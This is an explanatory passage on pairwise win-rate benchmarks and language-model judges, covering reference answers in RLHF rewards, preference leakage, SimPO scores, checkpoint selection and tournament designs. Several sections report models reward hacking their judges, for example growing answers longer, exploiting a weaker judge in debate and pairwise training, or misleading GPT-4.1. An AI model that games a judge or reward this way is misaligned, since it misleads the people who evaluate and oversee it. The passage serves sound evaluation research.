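During training, some developers compare each of the model's answers with a reference answer, as a win-rate benchmark does. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025), for example, trains a model to maximize its chance of beating a fixed, known-good answer to each prompt.

If the judge scores each answer, the Bradley–Terry formula turns the gap between an answer's score and the reference answer's into a chance of winning, which becomes the reward. The answer with the highest score earns the highest reward whatever the reference, even if the judge overrates it. The reference changes only how strongly training favors that answer. Once the chance of winning reaches 95%, the incentive to raise the score further is less than a fifth of what it was at 50%. A reference answer should therefore slow reward hacking, but the model can still earn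 more reward by giving answers the judge overrates.

*Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports roughly this result for a chatbot trained for emotional conversation. With a judge that scored single answers, hacking began after about 3,000 training samples, when the answers suddenly grew much longer. When the reward was instead the chance of beating a fixed, high-quality answer, hacking began at about 4,000 samples. A plain win-or-loss reward also delayed it.

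The judge in that test had earlier chosen the better answer in 98% of pairs similar to its training data. The team's own judge, which reasons before comparing an answer with the reference, scored 93% under a stricter measure that counted a pair only if it chose correctly with the answers in both orders. But training with it was much steadier, with no sudden jump in reward.

For the final chatbot, the team avoided references that were too easy or too hard to beat. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro answers graded three out of five and dropped prompts on which the chatbot already won consistently. As with benchmarks, a comparison that nearly always has the same winner provides little information.

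In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used the same formula, with the starting model's answers as references. They trained Gemma2-2B with several kinds of reward and had DeepSeek-V3, which had not supplied the rewards, judge the results. They measured win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval's prompts and scores on MT-Bench, which rates answers out of ten without a reference model.

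| Reward in training | Length-controlled win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 4.6 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.9 |
| Chance of beating a reference answer | 70.8% | 5.1 |
| Score rescaled to its range so far, no reference | 67.0% | 4.9 |
| Logarithm of the chance of beating a high reference score | 47.6% | 4.8 |

The model that learned to beat reference answers also improved by half a point on MT-Bench, so its gain was not confined to comparisons with the reference. The improvement is modest, but it is some of the better evidence that such training can make a model better in general.

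The reference may not account for most of the benefit. Rescaling the scores worked almost as well without one, and the win rate still fell during training with the logarithmic reward, which used a reference. Fu and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to limiting the reward, which steadies the critic, a second network that predicts future rewards. The effect was smaller with GRPO, the critic-free training method that Liu and colleagues used.

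### Comparing two of the model's own answers

A pairwise reward doesn't need a fixed reference, because the judge can compare two answers from the model being trained. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using mathematics problems with known answers. The model being trained soon became stronger than the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

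When the judge evaluated one solution at a time, the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, although its reward kept rising. The main remedy was debate, in which the same model was also trained to criticize its own solutions. Debate raised the peak to 74.7% and largely prevented the later decline.

In a preliminary test, the judge instead compared two solutions to the same problem. The solution it chose received a reward of 1 and the other received 0. The researchers had hoped that seeing a correct solution would make the judge harder to fool. But the model learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge read one solution at a time, even with the same total number of judgments. The judge was choosing between solutions for reasons other than correctness.

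*Echo-N1* compared every answer with the same fixed reference, so all of the model's answers to a prompt could lose. When a judge instead compares two of the model's own answers, it has to reward one even if both are wrong, and it may choose the more persuasive one.

The two solutions in a pair are often both right or both wrong. If 65% of solutions are correct and errors are independent, this happens in 0.65² + 0.35², or about 55%, of pairs. The real share is probably higher, because both attempts tend to fail on hard problems. In these pairs, the judge's choice cannot depend on which final answer is correct.

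The incentive to appeal to the judge also lasts longer when a model's answers are compared with each other instead of with a fixed reference. As a model pulls ahead of a fixed reference, each new trick adds less to its win rate. Its own answers improve along with it, so comparisons between them stay close to even and new tricks still help an answer win.

The two studies also started from different baseline rewards. Zhang and colleagues replaced an unlimited score with a probability, which can't exceed 1. Kenton and colleagues' baseline was the share of the judge's votes that a solution received, which is already between 0 and 1.

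This may also explain a more favorable result for pairwise rewards in *Pref-GRPO* (2025), a study of image generation. Like *Echo-N1*, it replaced a raw score with a comparison, in this case by turning one reward model's scores into win rates among images made for the same prompt. The images then drifted much less toward a dark style than when training maximized the scores directly.

Kenton and colleagues' result is tentative because they did not hold out any problems in the pairwise test to check generalization, and they did not examine the solutions in detail. Liu and colleagues' results are consistent with this finding. Their pairwise-trained model, whose reward was the share of wins against its other answers to the same prompt, misled GPT-4.1 more successfully than the single-answer version did. But its judge was also twice as large, so the pairwise reward may not be the reason.

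### Training against one fixed opponent

None of these studies isolates the inflation that comes from the reference. A direct test would train several copies of a model, each to beat a different reference's answers, and then score every copy against every reference with the same judge and prompts. Few such experiments have been published.

The closest is the one by Munos and colleagues, who varied how much weight the blended opponent gave to the fixed starting model. PaLM 2 judged these results:

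| Weight on the fixed starting model | Win rate against the starting model | Win rate against the RLHF model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (training against itself) | 98.3% | 48.9% |
| 1/8 | 98.2% | 59.8% |
| 1/4 | 98.9% | 51.9% |
| 3/8 | 98.7% | 56.1% |
| 1/2 | 98.5% | 50.1% |
| 5/8 | 98.2% | 43.6% |
| 3/4 | 96.5% | 28.4% |
| 1 (fixed opponent only) | 94.3% | 14.8% |

Weights up to one half cause no clear harm. At higher weights, results against the RLHF model get steadily worse, while the win rate against the starting model barely changes until the last two rows. A benchmark that used the starting model as its reference would hide most of the difference between these models. The last model's 14.8% win rate against the RLHF model is close to the 14% or so that Bradley–Terry predicts from the two models' win rates against the starting model, so the result shows no sign that the last model had specialized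 in beating its fixed opponent.

The experiment is a limited guide to current benchmarks. It used small summarization models from 2023. Because they all started from the same model, it can't show what happens when a model is trained against answers from one model family and then compared with a reference from another.

Experiments with other kinds of opponent also suggest that a model can stop learning from a fixed one. In *Search Self-play* (2025), one model wrote search tasks and another solved them. When the task writer stayed fixed, the solver's reward soon leveled off near 0.9, and the solver ended up less capable than when both models kept learning. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) trained programs to play a card game. Programs that trained against themselves did better even against the fixed opponent than programs that trained only against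 that opponent.

*Beyond Successful Play* (2026) found something more like specialization in language models playing a hiding game. After reinforcement learning, a model scored well against an opponent that follows a simple rule but poorly against GPT-5.4. There are no matching scores from before that training, so the gap may just reflect that GPT-5.4 is harder to beat.

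## Training data taken from the benchmark's prompts or the judge's outputs

A win rate can be misleadingly high even when no judge supplies rewards during training. A developer may train on prompts like the benchmark's, or on answers written by the judge. Preference data may happen to suit the judge, and a developer who tests many checkpoints (saved versions of a model) may publish one that scored well by chance. These are ordinary practices that can also make a model better.

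### Training on Arena conversations

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, tested how much a model gains from training on Chatbot Arena data. They fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter base model three times for the same number of steps, taking 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples from Arena battles and the rest from a private collection of instructions, multilingual tasks, mathematics and code. GPT-4o compared each model's answers to Arena-Hard's 500 prompts with those of the reference model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They also tested the fine-tuned models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on academic and professional subjects.

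| Share of Arena data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Strength relative to the reference | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | −1.18 | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | −0.29 | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 0.00 | 65.9% |

The full gain equals about 200 points on Arena's scale, and three quarters of it came with the first 30% of Arena data. The paper's headline 112% improvement is the relative increase in win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, and its size depends on the reference model. Against a reference one log-odds unit weaker, the same gain in strength would raise the win rate from 45.5% to 73.0%, a relative increase of only 60%.

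Memorized prompts probably explain little of this. Singh and colleagues describe Arena-Hard as held out from training, but Arena's users often submit similar prompts, so the training data could still contain close copies of the benchmark's prompts. About 9% of the prompts that Arena sent to Cohere's models in December 2024 appeared again, identical or nearly identical, in January 2025. If 9% of Arena-Hard's prompts had close copies in the training data and the model won on every one, its win rate would rise from 23.5% to only about 30%. A large training set could contain copies of more prompts, but a small model would be unlikely to win on all of them.

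The team concludes from the flat MMLU scores that the gains are specific to Arena. The flat scores are weak evidence for this, because MMLU mostly tests knowledge that a model acquires before fine-tuning. They might barely move even if the model became much better at answering users' requests. A more useful test would keep the same judge and reference model but take open-ended prompts from another source, such as WildBench.

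The prompts are the most likely of the three possible sources of inflation here. Nothing suggests that training exploited weaknesses in Llama's answers. The judge may have contributed, since fine-tuning examples contain answers as well as prompts, and the model may have learned a style from the Arena examples that GPT-4o rates highly.

Arena replied that the experiment used a fixed set of prompts and a language-model judge, so it cannot show that Arena data raises a model's rating on Chatbot Arena itself. That is correct, but it leaves the result for Arena-Hard intact. Arena-Hard's high correlation with Arena's ranking across existing models doesn't guarantee that a model tuned to such prompts will rise equally on both. (Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on Arena.)

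Much of the gain may well be real, because Arena-Hard's prompts came from actual users and a model trained on similar requests should serve those users better. The score is misleading when a developer presents it as evidence of quality on other kinds of requests.

### Learning from the judge's answers

The developers of AlpacaEval warn on its leaderboard that GPT-4 and Claude may favor models trained on their outputs. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of bias in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned a separate copy of a base model on each set of answers. The three original models then judged the fine-tuned copies against one another on the prompts of Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.

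On AlpacaEval's prompts, GPT-4o preferred its own student to Gemini's 55.1% of the time. Gemini preferred GPT-4o's student only 36.8% of the time. To summarize such disagreements, the team takes each student's win rate according to its own teacher and calculates how far it exceeds the average of the two judges' figures:

- GPT-4o's student: (55.1 − 45.95)/45.95 = 19.9%
- Gemini's student: (63.2 − 54.05)/54.05 = 16.9%

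The leakage score is the mean of the two, 18.4%. The underlying disagreement between the judges corresponds to about 130 points on Arena's scale. If both judges are equally biased, GPT-4o would give its student a win rate of about 59% against an equally good model.

Averaged over both benchmarks, the leakage score for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair was 23.6% with students built on Mistral-7B and 27.9% with students built on Qwen-2.5-14B. For Llama and Gemini, it was 16.4% and 21.9%, respectively, and for GPT-4o and Llama it was close to zero. A score near zero doesn't prove that two judges are fair, because any preference they share cancels out.

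The team also varied how closely the judge was related to the teacher, using Mistral-7B students:

| Relation between judge and teacher | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher had itself learned from the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Teacher had itself learned from the judge's answers, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series (GPT-4 Turbo judges GPT-4o's student) | 8.9% |
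| Same family, older series (GPT-3.5 Turbo judges GPT-4o's student) | 2.8% |

A judge's preferences can thus pass through two rounds of training almost undiminished. The score in the last row may be low partly because the older judges are less accurate, since noisier verdicts would hide some of the favoritism.

Much of the effect seems to come from style. The judges could not reliably recognize their own students' answers, but a small text classifier identified which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Mathematical questions, which have definite answers, produced the least leakage.

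Leakage also grew with the teacher's share of the training data, with no threshold below which it disappeared. It was much smaller, at 5.2%, when the teachers only chose between pairs of answers and the students learned from those choices by DPO. That experiment used a single round of training on stored choices, so it is weak evidence about models that a judge rewards directly over many steps.

Two judges can disagree without either being wrong, so it matters how their verdicts compare with people's. Three annotators compared the students' answers to 100 of AlpacaEval's questions. Relative to the annotators, Gemini favored its own student the most of the judges, and Llama the least. The team also tested GPT-4 on pairs with human labels. Its rate of errors in favor of the related model was 17.8 points higher than its rate of errors against that model. But the paper's main text and appendix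 describe these pairs differently, so the favored answers may have been GPT-4's own rather than a student's.

This inflation comes from the judge, since the students were compared with one another and not with a fixed reference. But the leakage score compares students of different teachers and doesn't measure how much any of them improved. Training on GPT-4o's answers probably makes a raw 7-billion-parameter model far more useful, and any competent judge would detect the improvement. The judge's bias matters most when a benchmark ranks GPT-4o's student against a similar model trained on a different teacher's answers.

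### A 9-billion-parameter model above GPT-4 Turbo

Learning from preferences caused little leakage in that experiment, yet it has produced some of the most surprising scores on AlpacaEval 2. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, introduced a simpler alternative to DPO. It scores an answer y to a prompt x by the average log-probability that the model gives to each token:

reward = (β/|y|) · log π(y | x)

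Here |y| is the answer's length in tokens, π is the model's probability of writing that answer, and β is a constant. Training pushes the reward of the preferred answer above that of the rejected one by a fixed margin. The team calls this reward "reference-free" because, unlike DPO's, it doesn't use the starting model's probabilities. The term doesn't refer to the benchmark's reference model.

According to the *gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO Model Card*, the SimPO training of Google's Gemma-2-9B-it used prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection, and preferences from a small reward model called ArmoRM. The tuned model's length-controlled win rate was 72.4%, far above those of much larger models.

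LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) has October 2025 ratings for the same models, based on human votes on hard prompts. The table converts the AlpacaEval win rates to the same scale and gives each model's lead over GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023), the reference model in AlpacaEval 2.

| Model | Length-controlled win rate | Lead on AlpacaEval 2 | Lead on Arena | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, SimPO | 72.4% | +168 | −41 | +209 |
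| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 55.0% | +35 | +3 | +32 |
| Gemma-2-9B, before SimPO | 51.1% | +8 | −57 | +65 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 40.5% | −67 | +16 | −83 |
| Llama-3-70B | 34.4% | −112 | −33 | −79 |

According to Arena's ratings, the tuned model should beat the reference about 44% of the time, not 72%. Human voters may be less consistent than GPT-4 Turbo, which would shrink the gap between the two models' ratings, but that alone could not turn a lead of 168 points into a deficit of 41.

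Gemma's score was already 65 points too high by this measure before the SimPO training. The training then added 160 points on AlpacaEval but only 16 on Arena. The tuned model had just 2,564 votes, so the Arena gain could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 29 points. Even a 29-point gain would be less than a fifth of the gain on AlpacaEval.

Some of the mismatch may come from the prompts. AlpacaEval's are mainly simple instructions, as its developers acknowledge, while these Arena ratings cover only hard prompts. Arena-Hard allows a rough check because it uses a language-model judge to compare responses to hard prompts. The SimPO model won 59.1% there against an early GPT-4, equivalent to a lead of 64 rating points, while Arena's voters put it 32 points behind the same model. The mismatch on hard prompts is about 96 points. On AlpacaEval it is about 155 points, based on the raw win rate of 65.9%,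 which is the fairer comparison because the Arena-Hard score has no length correction.

By this estimate, prompts explain nearly 40% of the mismatch and the judge explains most of the rest. If the same split applies to the 144 points of training gain that the voters did not confirm, about 90 points come from the judge's preferences. The other 55 or so could be a real improvement on simpler requests. This calculation is crude, especially since Arena-Hard gives heavy wins triple weight. The reference is a less likely cause of the mismatch, because the model scored well against two different reference models.

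Meng and colleagues also tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where the costs are easier to see:

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Length-controlled win rate | MT-Bench, GPT-4 as judge | GSM8K (grade-school math) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SimPO | 26.0% | 8.1 | 68.7% |
| SimPO with ArmoRM's preferences | 53.7% | 8.0 | 55.7% |
| The same, while also imitating preferred answers | 41.4% | – | 64.1% |

The win rate doubled, while the score out of ten on MT-Bench hardly changed and math accuracy fell by 13 points. Also training the model to imitate the preferred answers restored most of the lost math accuracy but erased almost half of the gain in win rate. A developer who looked only at AlpacaEval would have chosen the version that was worse at math.

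Still, the Gemma model did improve, rising from 36th to 25th on Chatbot Arena. In September 2024 it ranked first there among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. A year later its hard-prompt rating was only 8 points below Llama-3-70B's, a model nearly eight times its size. The voters confirmed that SimPO produced a very good small model, but not one better than GPT-4 Turbo.

### Publishing the best of ten checkpoints

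A score can also rise with no change to the training. Suppose a developer saves ten equally good checkpoints and scores each on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. Near 50%, a plain win rate has a standard error of 1.76 points. The highest of ten independent draws from a bell curve averages 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the top score will average about 2.7 points above the checkpoints' true win rate. AlpacaEval 2's graded verdicts are somewhat less noisy. With the standard errors of about 1.4 points that Meng and colleagues report for their better models, the figure is 2.2 points. Many of the gains that papers report are no larger than that, and the benchmark's ranking often differs from voters' rankings when models are that close.

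Sharing the same prompts reduces this advantage. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two checkpoints, the expected advantage of the best of ten is

1.54 × standard error × √(1 − ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, the 2.7 points shrink to 1.9, because an unusually favorable set of prompts raises all the checkpoints' scores together and doesn't affect which one is selected.

The prompts, the judge and the reference can all contribute to the luck. A checkpoint may happen to do well on these particular prompts, or benefit from verdicts that would change if the judge ran again. The reference usually has only one stored answer per prompt, so a checkpoint can also gain when some of those answers are unusually weak. Selection can also favor checkpoints that match the judge's systematic preferences, such as a preference for long answers.

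When checkpoints really differ, picking the one with the highest score also tends to find a better model. If the standard deviation of their true win rates equals the standard error, and the errors are independent, the best of ten will score about 3.8 points above average, and half of that lead will come from a higher true win rate. In general, this share is the variance of the true win rates divided by the variance of the measured ones.

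Training the Gemma model at three learning rates gave length-controlled win rates of 71.7%, 72.4% and 71.0%. The published score of 72.4% is 0.7 points above the average, so choosing the best of these runs explains almost none of the model's lead. Earlier rounds of tuning could have raised the score by more.

The same question arises in a dispute about Chatbot Arena. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private Meta models on the site in the weeks before Meta released Llama 4. They also submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Arena responded, correctly, that the error ranges overlap. But a developer allowed to keep only the higher rating would still gain from the difference.

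The two sides' estimates are closer than the dispute suggests. Singh and colleagues calculate that the best of 50 identical models, with 3,000 votes each, gains an average of 17.7 points from luck. Their approximate formula overestimates the gain; an exact calculation under their assumptions gives about 14 points. Arena estimates about 11.

Singh and colleagues get a much larger gain, about 56 points, when the 50 models' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and they treat all of it as bias. The exact figure is about 47 points, of which 43 come from a better model and 4 from luck. Arena is therefore right that most of such a gain is real, at least by its voters' standards, but the gain is still unfair to a competitor who can submit only one model.

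Arena also points out that the luck fades as new votes arrive, but it persists on a benchmark with fixed prompts and stored reference answers. Although rerunning AlpacaEval would average out some of the judge's random variation, the winning checkpoint would keep whatever advantage it had on those 805 prompts.

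## Choosing, renewing or replacing the reference

A benchmark whose reference answers never change falls further behind with each new generation of models. Its developers can choose the reference more carefully, replace it from time to time, use several, or do without one. These remedies require very different amounts of judging. The table shows the number of pairings needed to rank 22 models and then to add one more. In each pairing, the judge compares two models on every prompt.

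| Method | Pairings for 22 models | Pairings for a 23rd |
|---|---|---|
| One of the 22 as the reference | 21 | 1 |
| Three of the 22 as references | 60 | 3 |
| Swiss-style tournament | 75 | 5 |
| All pairs | 231 | 22 |

### A decision rule and a ten-prompt pilot

The cheapest remedy is to avoid a shared reference where nobody needs one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues propose a rule with four steps:

1. If there is a natural opponent, use it. A team with a new training method can compare each rival directly with its own model, but should draw no conclusions about how the rivals rank among themselves.
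2. With two or three models, compare all pairs, because an outside reference would save nothing.
3. With four or more, decide whether you need a full ranking. A paper may only have to show that its method beats a standard baseline and that an improved version beats the original. It can then report those two win rates and nothing else.
4. If you do need a full ranking, use similar leaderboards to rule out the strongest and weakest models as references. Estimate the chosen model's informative share on a small sample, and publish the share with the results.

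The *Language Model Council* trial showed that reputation alone is a poor guide, so the pilot in the last step matters. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested how small the pilot can be. They drew ten prompts and a handful of test models at random, calculated the informative share for each of the 22 candidate references, and compared these estimates with the shares on all 750 prompts. Over 30 repetitions, the correlation was above 0.86 with three test models and above 0.91 with eight or more. The least informative candidates always ranked in the bottom three.

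Screening all 22 candidates against eight of the models takes about 1,400 verdicts, compared with 15,750 for a full run with one reference. A developer with a shortlist of three or four candidates would need far fewer.

The pilot is better for rejecting a bad reference than for finding the best one. Nearly half of the variance in the full informative shares comes from o3 alone, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Among the 17 acceptable references, those with shares of 56% or more, the share explains only about 6% of the variation in how well a reference reproduced the all-pairs ranking, compared with 59% for the full set. A developer who has ruled out the extremes can therefore stop searching for a better reference.

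If the share were published, readers could see how many prompts helped to separate the models. They would also need to know how often the judge's verdict changes on a second run, because random changes raise the share too.

A good choice doesn't stay good. Don-Yehiya and colleagues stress that the reference has to move up as the models under test improve.

### Linking an old scale to a new one

Replacing the reference spreads out scores that had bunched near 100%, but the new scores are not comparable with the old ones. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a single extra pairing between the two references is enough to convert them. If the new reference beats the old one with win rate w, then

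strength on the new scale = strength on the old scale − ln(w/(1 − w))

A model's expected odds against the new reference are its odds against the old reference divided by the new reference's odds against the old one. Suppose models A and B have win rates of 95% and 93% against the old reference, and the new reference beats the old one on 92% of prompts. A's odds are 19 to 1 and the new reference's are 11.5 to 1, so A's odds against the new reference should be 19/11.5, or 1.65 to 1, which is a win rate of 62%. The same calculation gives B 54%.

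The conversion widens the gap between A and B from two points to almost nine, but it adds no information. With 500 prompts, A's converted score has a standard error of about 6 points, because it combines the error in A's old score with the error in the link. Restoring the benchmark's ability to separate A from B requires a fresh run against the new reference, which would give A's score a standard error of 2.2 points.

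If the old models' answers are still on file, a language-model judge can often compare them with the new reference's answers for under $10 per model, going by AlpacaEval's documented price. Converting old win rates to the new reference is therefore mainly useful for models whose answers are lost. The conversion is more precise when developers replace the reference early. With 500 prompts, the estimated gap in strength between the old and new references has a standard error of 0.11 units if the new reference wins 80% of the time, and 0.21 if it wins 95%.

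The conversion assumes that the difference between the two references is the same whichever model they are compared with. We can test this on WildBench, because Xu and colleagues list the rewards of 21 models against each of its three references. We use the scores against GPT-4 Turbo as the old scale and those against Claude 3 Haiku as the new one, and convert each reward r into a win rate of (100 + r)/2 percent and then into a strength. If the assumption holds, all 21 models should move up by the same amount from the old scale to the new one.

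The shifts are nearly equal, averaging 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.07, and sampling error could account for much of that spread. But the choice of model used to link the scales still matters. Nemotron-4 340B moved by 1.02 and Gemini 1.5 Flash by 0.78, so linking through one instead of the other would change every converted score by about 41 points on Arena's scale. Rejudging five of the old models and averaging their shifts would reduce the standard error of the link to about 0.03.

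When the reference changes, everything else must stay the same, including the judge, the prompts and the scoring rule. No single pairing could have linked AlpacaEval's two versions, because the judge and the scoring rule changed along with the reference.

### Three references for three times the price

Several references can cover a wider range of models than one. On WildBench, the small model Gemma-2B got a reward of −86 against GPT-4 Turbo. That is a win rate of 7%, at which each prompt provides about a quarter of the maximum information. Against Llama-2-70B-chat it got −59, which provides about 65% of the maximum. GPT-4 Turbo is the more informative reference for GPT-4o, at the other end of the list. Averaging results across references also dilutes any advantage that one reference gives to models from its own family.

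The best evidence for this approach comes from models with similar scores. Xu and colleagues calculated Kendall's tau with Arena for WildBench's average and for each reference separately:

| Reference | Every pair | Within 10 points | Within 5 points | Within 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of three | 0.900 | 0.538 | 0.579 | 0.455 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.890 | 0.543 | 0.368 | 0.000 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.852 | 0.442 | 0.100 | −0.333 |
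| Llama-2-70B-chat | 0.852 | 0.333 | 0.091 | −0.429 |

The last column is weaker evidence than it looks because it covers very few pairs of models. Only 11 pairs are within two points of each other on the average score, and the average puts eight of them in the same order as Arena. For the single references, the column covers six to nine pairs, which are not the same ones. On the average's 11 pairs, using Claude 3 Haiku as the reference matches Arena's order for seven, GPT-4 Turbo for five (with one tie) and Llama-2-70B-chat for four. The average therefore beats the best single reference by one pair but costs three times as much. Its lead over Haiku is also about one pair in the full list of 21 models.

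Xu and colleagues then tested whether using several references would help if the total number of verdicts stayed the same. They assigned each of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts a reference drawn at random from two or more strength tiers and ranked the 46 test models with a Bradley–Terry fit. The six mixtures had taus between 0.67 and 0.72, whereas single references averaged between 0.71 and 0.75, depending on their tier. For models within ten points of each other, the taus were 0.36 to 0.38 with mixtures and 0.41 to 0.42 with single references. Mixing references therefore did not improve the rankings and may have made them slightly worse.

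This suggests that WildBench's average benefits at least partly from having three times as many verdicts. A single reference with three times as many prompts would need the same number of verdicts and might work as well, but neither experiment tested that.

Replacing a bad reference can improve a ranking more than adding references would, and it takes fewer comparisons. In the 22-model experiment with DeepSeek-V3 as judge, replacing o3 with a randomly chosen model would raise the average tau with the all-pairs ranking by 0.10. Starting with a randomly chosen reference and adding all the others could raise it by at most 0.08.

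### Tournaments without a fixed reference

An all-pairs comparison needs no reference model. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* compares this design with AlpacaEval's fixed reference on 20 models, using Arena's ranking as the standard. With length control, Kendall's tau was 0.821 for AlpacaEval and 0.863 for the all-pairs tournament. Without length control, the values were 0.632 and 0.684.

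Those gains amount to four or five of the 190 pairs of models, and the tournament needed ten times as many pairings to achieve them. Some of the improvement may come from averaging more verdicts rather than from the tournament format, since the tournament averaged four verdicts on each pair of answers and AlpacaEval's leaderboard relies on one.

In the same data, length control brought about 18 more pairs into line with Arena's order at almost no cost. That figure overstates the benefit of length control, because the team used a version of Arena's ranking that already adjusts for style. Even so, correcting for a known preference of the judge seems to have helped more than removing the reference.

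To reduce the cost, the team designed a tournament inspired by binary search and by Swiss-system chess events, in which players with similar results meet. It builds the ranking one model at a time:

1. Put one randomly chosen model on the list.
2. Draw a new model at random. Its number of opponents is log₂ of the number of models already on the list, rounded up, with a minimum of one.
3. Choose the first opponent at random from the list. The judge compares the two models on every prompt, and a Bradley–Terry fit estimates the new model's strength.
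4. Choose the next opponent from the models it hasn't met, taking the one whose estimated strength is closest to its own. Judge that pairing and repeat the fit.
5. When the new model has met all its opponents, add it to the list and return to step 2.

Suppose 16 models are already on the list, with strengths of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 3.0, and a new model with a true strength of 2.1 is compared with four of them. If the first has a strength of 0.6, the new model should win about 82% of prompts, and the fit immediately places it near 2.1. It then meets the models at 2.0 and 2.2, and finally the one at 1.8 or 2.4. Ordinary binary search would use only the fact that the new model won the first match, which places it somewhere above 0.6. Using the size of the win allows a much bigger jump, provided that Bradley–Terry is roughly right.

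For 20 models, this takes 65 pairings instead of 190. In 2,000 trials at each of several list sizes, it agreed with Arena almost exactly as well as the all-pairs tournament did, and both agreed better than AlpacaEval. These trials used scores without length control, where AlpacaEval is weakest.

A mismatch between the new model and any one opponent distorts the ranking less than it would if that opponent were the only reference. But most of the method's comparisons are between closely matched models, where judges are least consistent, so a model's exact rank may still depend on which similarly ranked models it was compared with.

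Rounding the judge's probabilities to wins and losses before the fit had a small effect. In the all-pairs tournament without length control, it lowered tau from 0.684 to 0.663, a difference of two model pairs.

### Rankings that depend on who takes part

A tournament lacks one advantage of a fixed reference, because each model's result depends on which other models take part. If every pair of models is compared on the same number of prompts, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks the models in the same order as their average win rates. Adding a model changes those averages, and can also change the order of the existing models if the verdicts don't fit Bradley–Terry exactly.

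Entering near-copies of one model can change a tournament's ranking, as the four invented models from the discussion of transitivity show. A wins on 55% of prompts against B, 70% against R and 75% against S. B wins on 65% against R and 80% against S. In a tournament of these four, A averages 66.7% and B 63.3%. If the maker of S then enters three near-copies of it, A's average rises to 70.8% and B's to 71.7%, so B ranks first even though A still beats it directly.

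The same weakness has affected benchmarks that have no judge. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) studies leaderboards that combine results from many datasets with known answers. Under the paper's "mean win rate" rule, a model's score on each dataset is the share of models it matches or beats, and its final score is the average over datasets. HELM, a suite of benchmarks from Stanford, originally used this rule because its tests had different scales. In 2025 a new version, HELM Capabilities, switched to plain average scores, partly because a model's win rate depended on which other models were on the leaderboard.

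Yet the study's main result favors win rates. Gordienko and colleagues imagine a developer who can get a perfect score on any dataset by training on it, and calculate how many datasets the developer would have to train on to reach first place. The table gives the median over all models, treating each in turn as the one the developer wants to promote.

| Rule for combining datasets | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
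|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

When models are ranked by average score, very large gains on a few datasets can make up for ordinary results elsewhere. When they are ranked by mean win rate, a model can do no better on a dataset than beat every other model, so it has to overtake its rivals on many datasets. Finding the cheapest set of datasets is also NP-hard under mean win rate, so no known method is fast in every case, though standard software solved these examples exactly.

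Pairwise majority ranks A above B if A does at least as well on half or more of the datasets. No third model can affect that comparison, but the results can form a cycle. On both suites one model beat every other, so there was no cycle at the top.

This is a reason to keep average win rates when cheating means training on particular datasets. The protection is weaker in a tournament with a language-model judge, because the calculation assumes that training on one dataset leaves scores on the others unchanged. Text that fools the judge on one prompt may well fool it on all of them. The objection about near-copies also still applies. A developer can reduce the problem by fixing the pool of opponents in advance, which amounts to using a large set of references.

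### Human work as the reference

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark uses professionals' work as its reference. It covers 44 occupations, with 30 tasks each, such as producing a document or a set of slides. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can Already Do Some Work Tasks*, professionals from the same field rated the model's work as better than, as good as or worse than the professional's, without knowing which was which. The published comparison of seven models used a smaller set of 220 tasks, five per occupation.

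Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6%. TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* gives 38.8% for GPT-5, 34.1% for o3 and 12.4% for GPT-4o. It calls these figures win rates, but they count ties as full wins, as Vicuna's 45% did in 2023. If a tenth of Claude's results were ties, its win rate by the usual formula would be 42.6%. With 220 tasks, the standard error is more than 3 points, so the gap between GPT-5 and o3 could easily be due to chance.

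In later results, several models passed 50%, and the best reached roughly 74%. The newest flagship models are harder to rank. In October 2026, EconoTimes (2026) noted that OpenAI had not published a GDPval score for GPT-6 Astra, in an article about the model's results on a different benchmark.

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, has adapted the tasks into a benchmark called GDPval-AA, which rates models on an Elo scale. In September 2026 the company rated GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it may have done less work on each.

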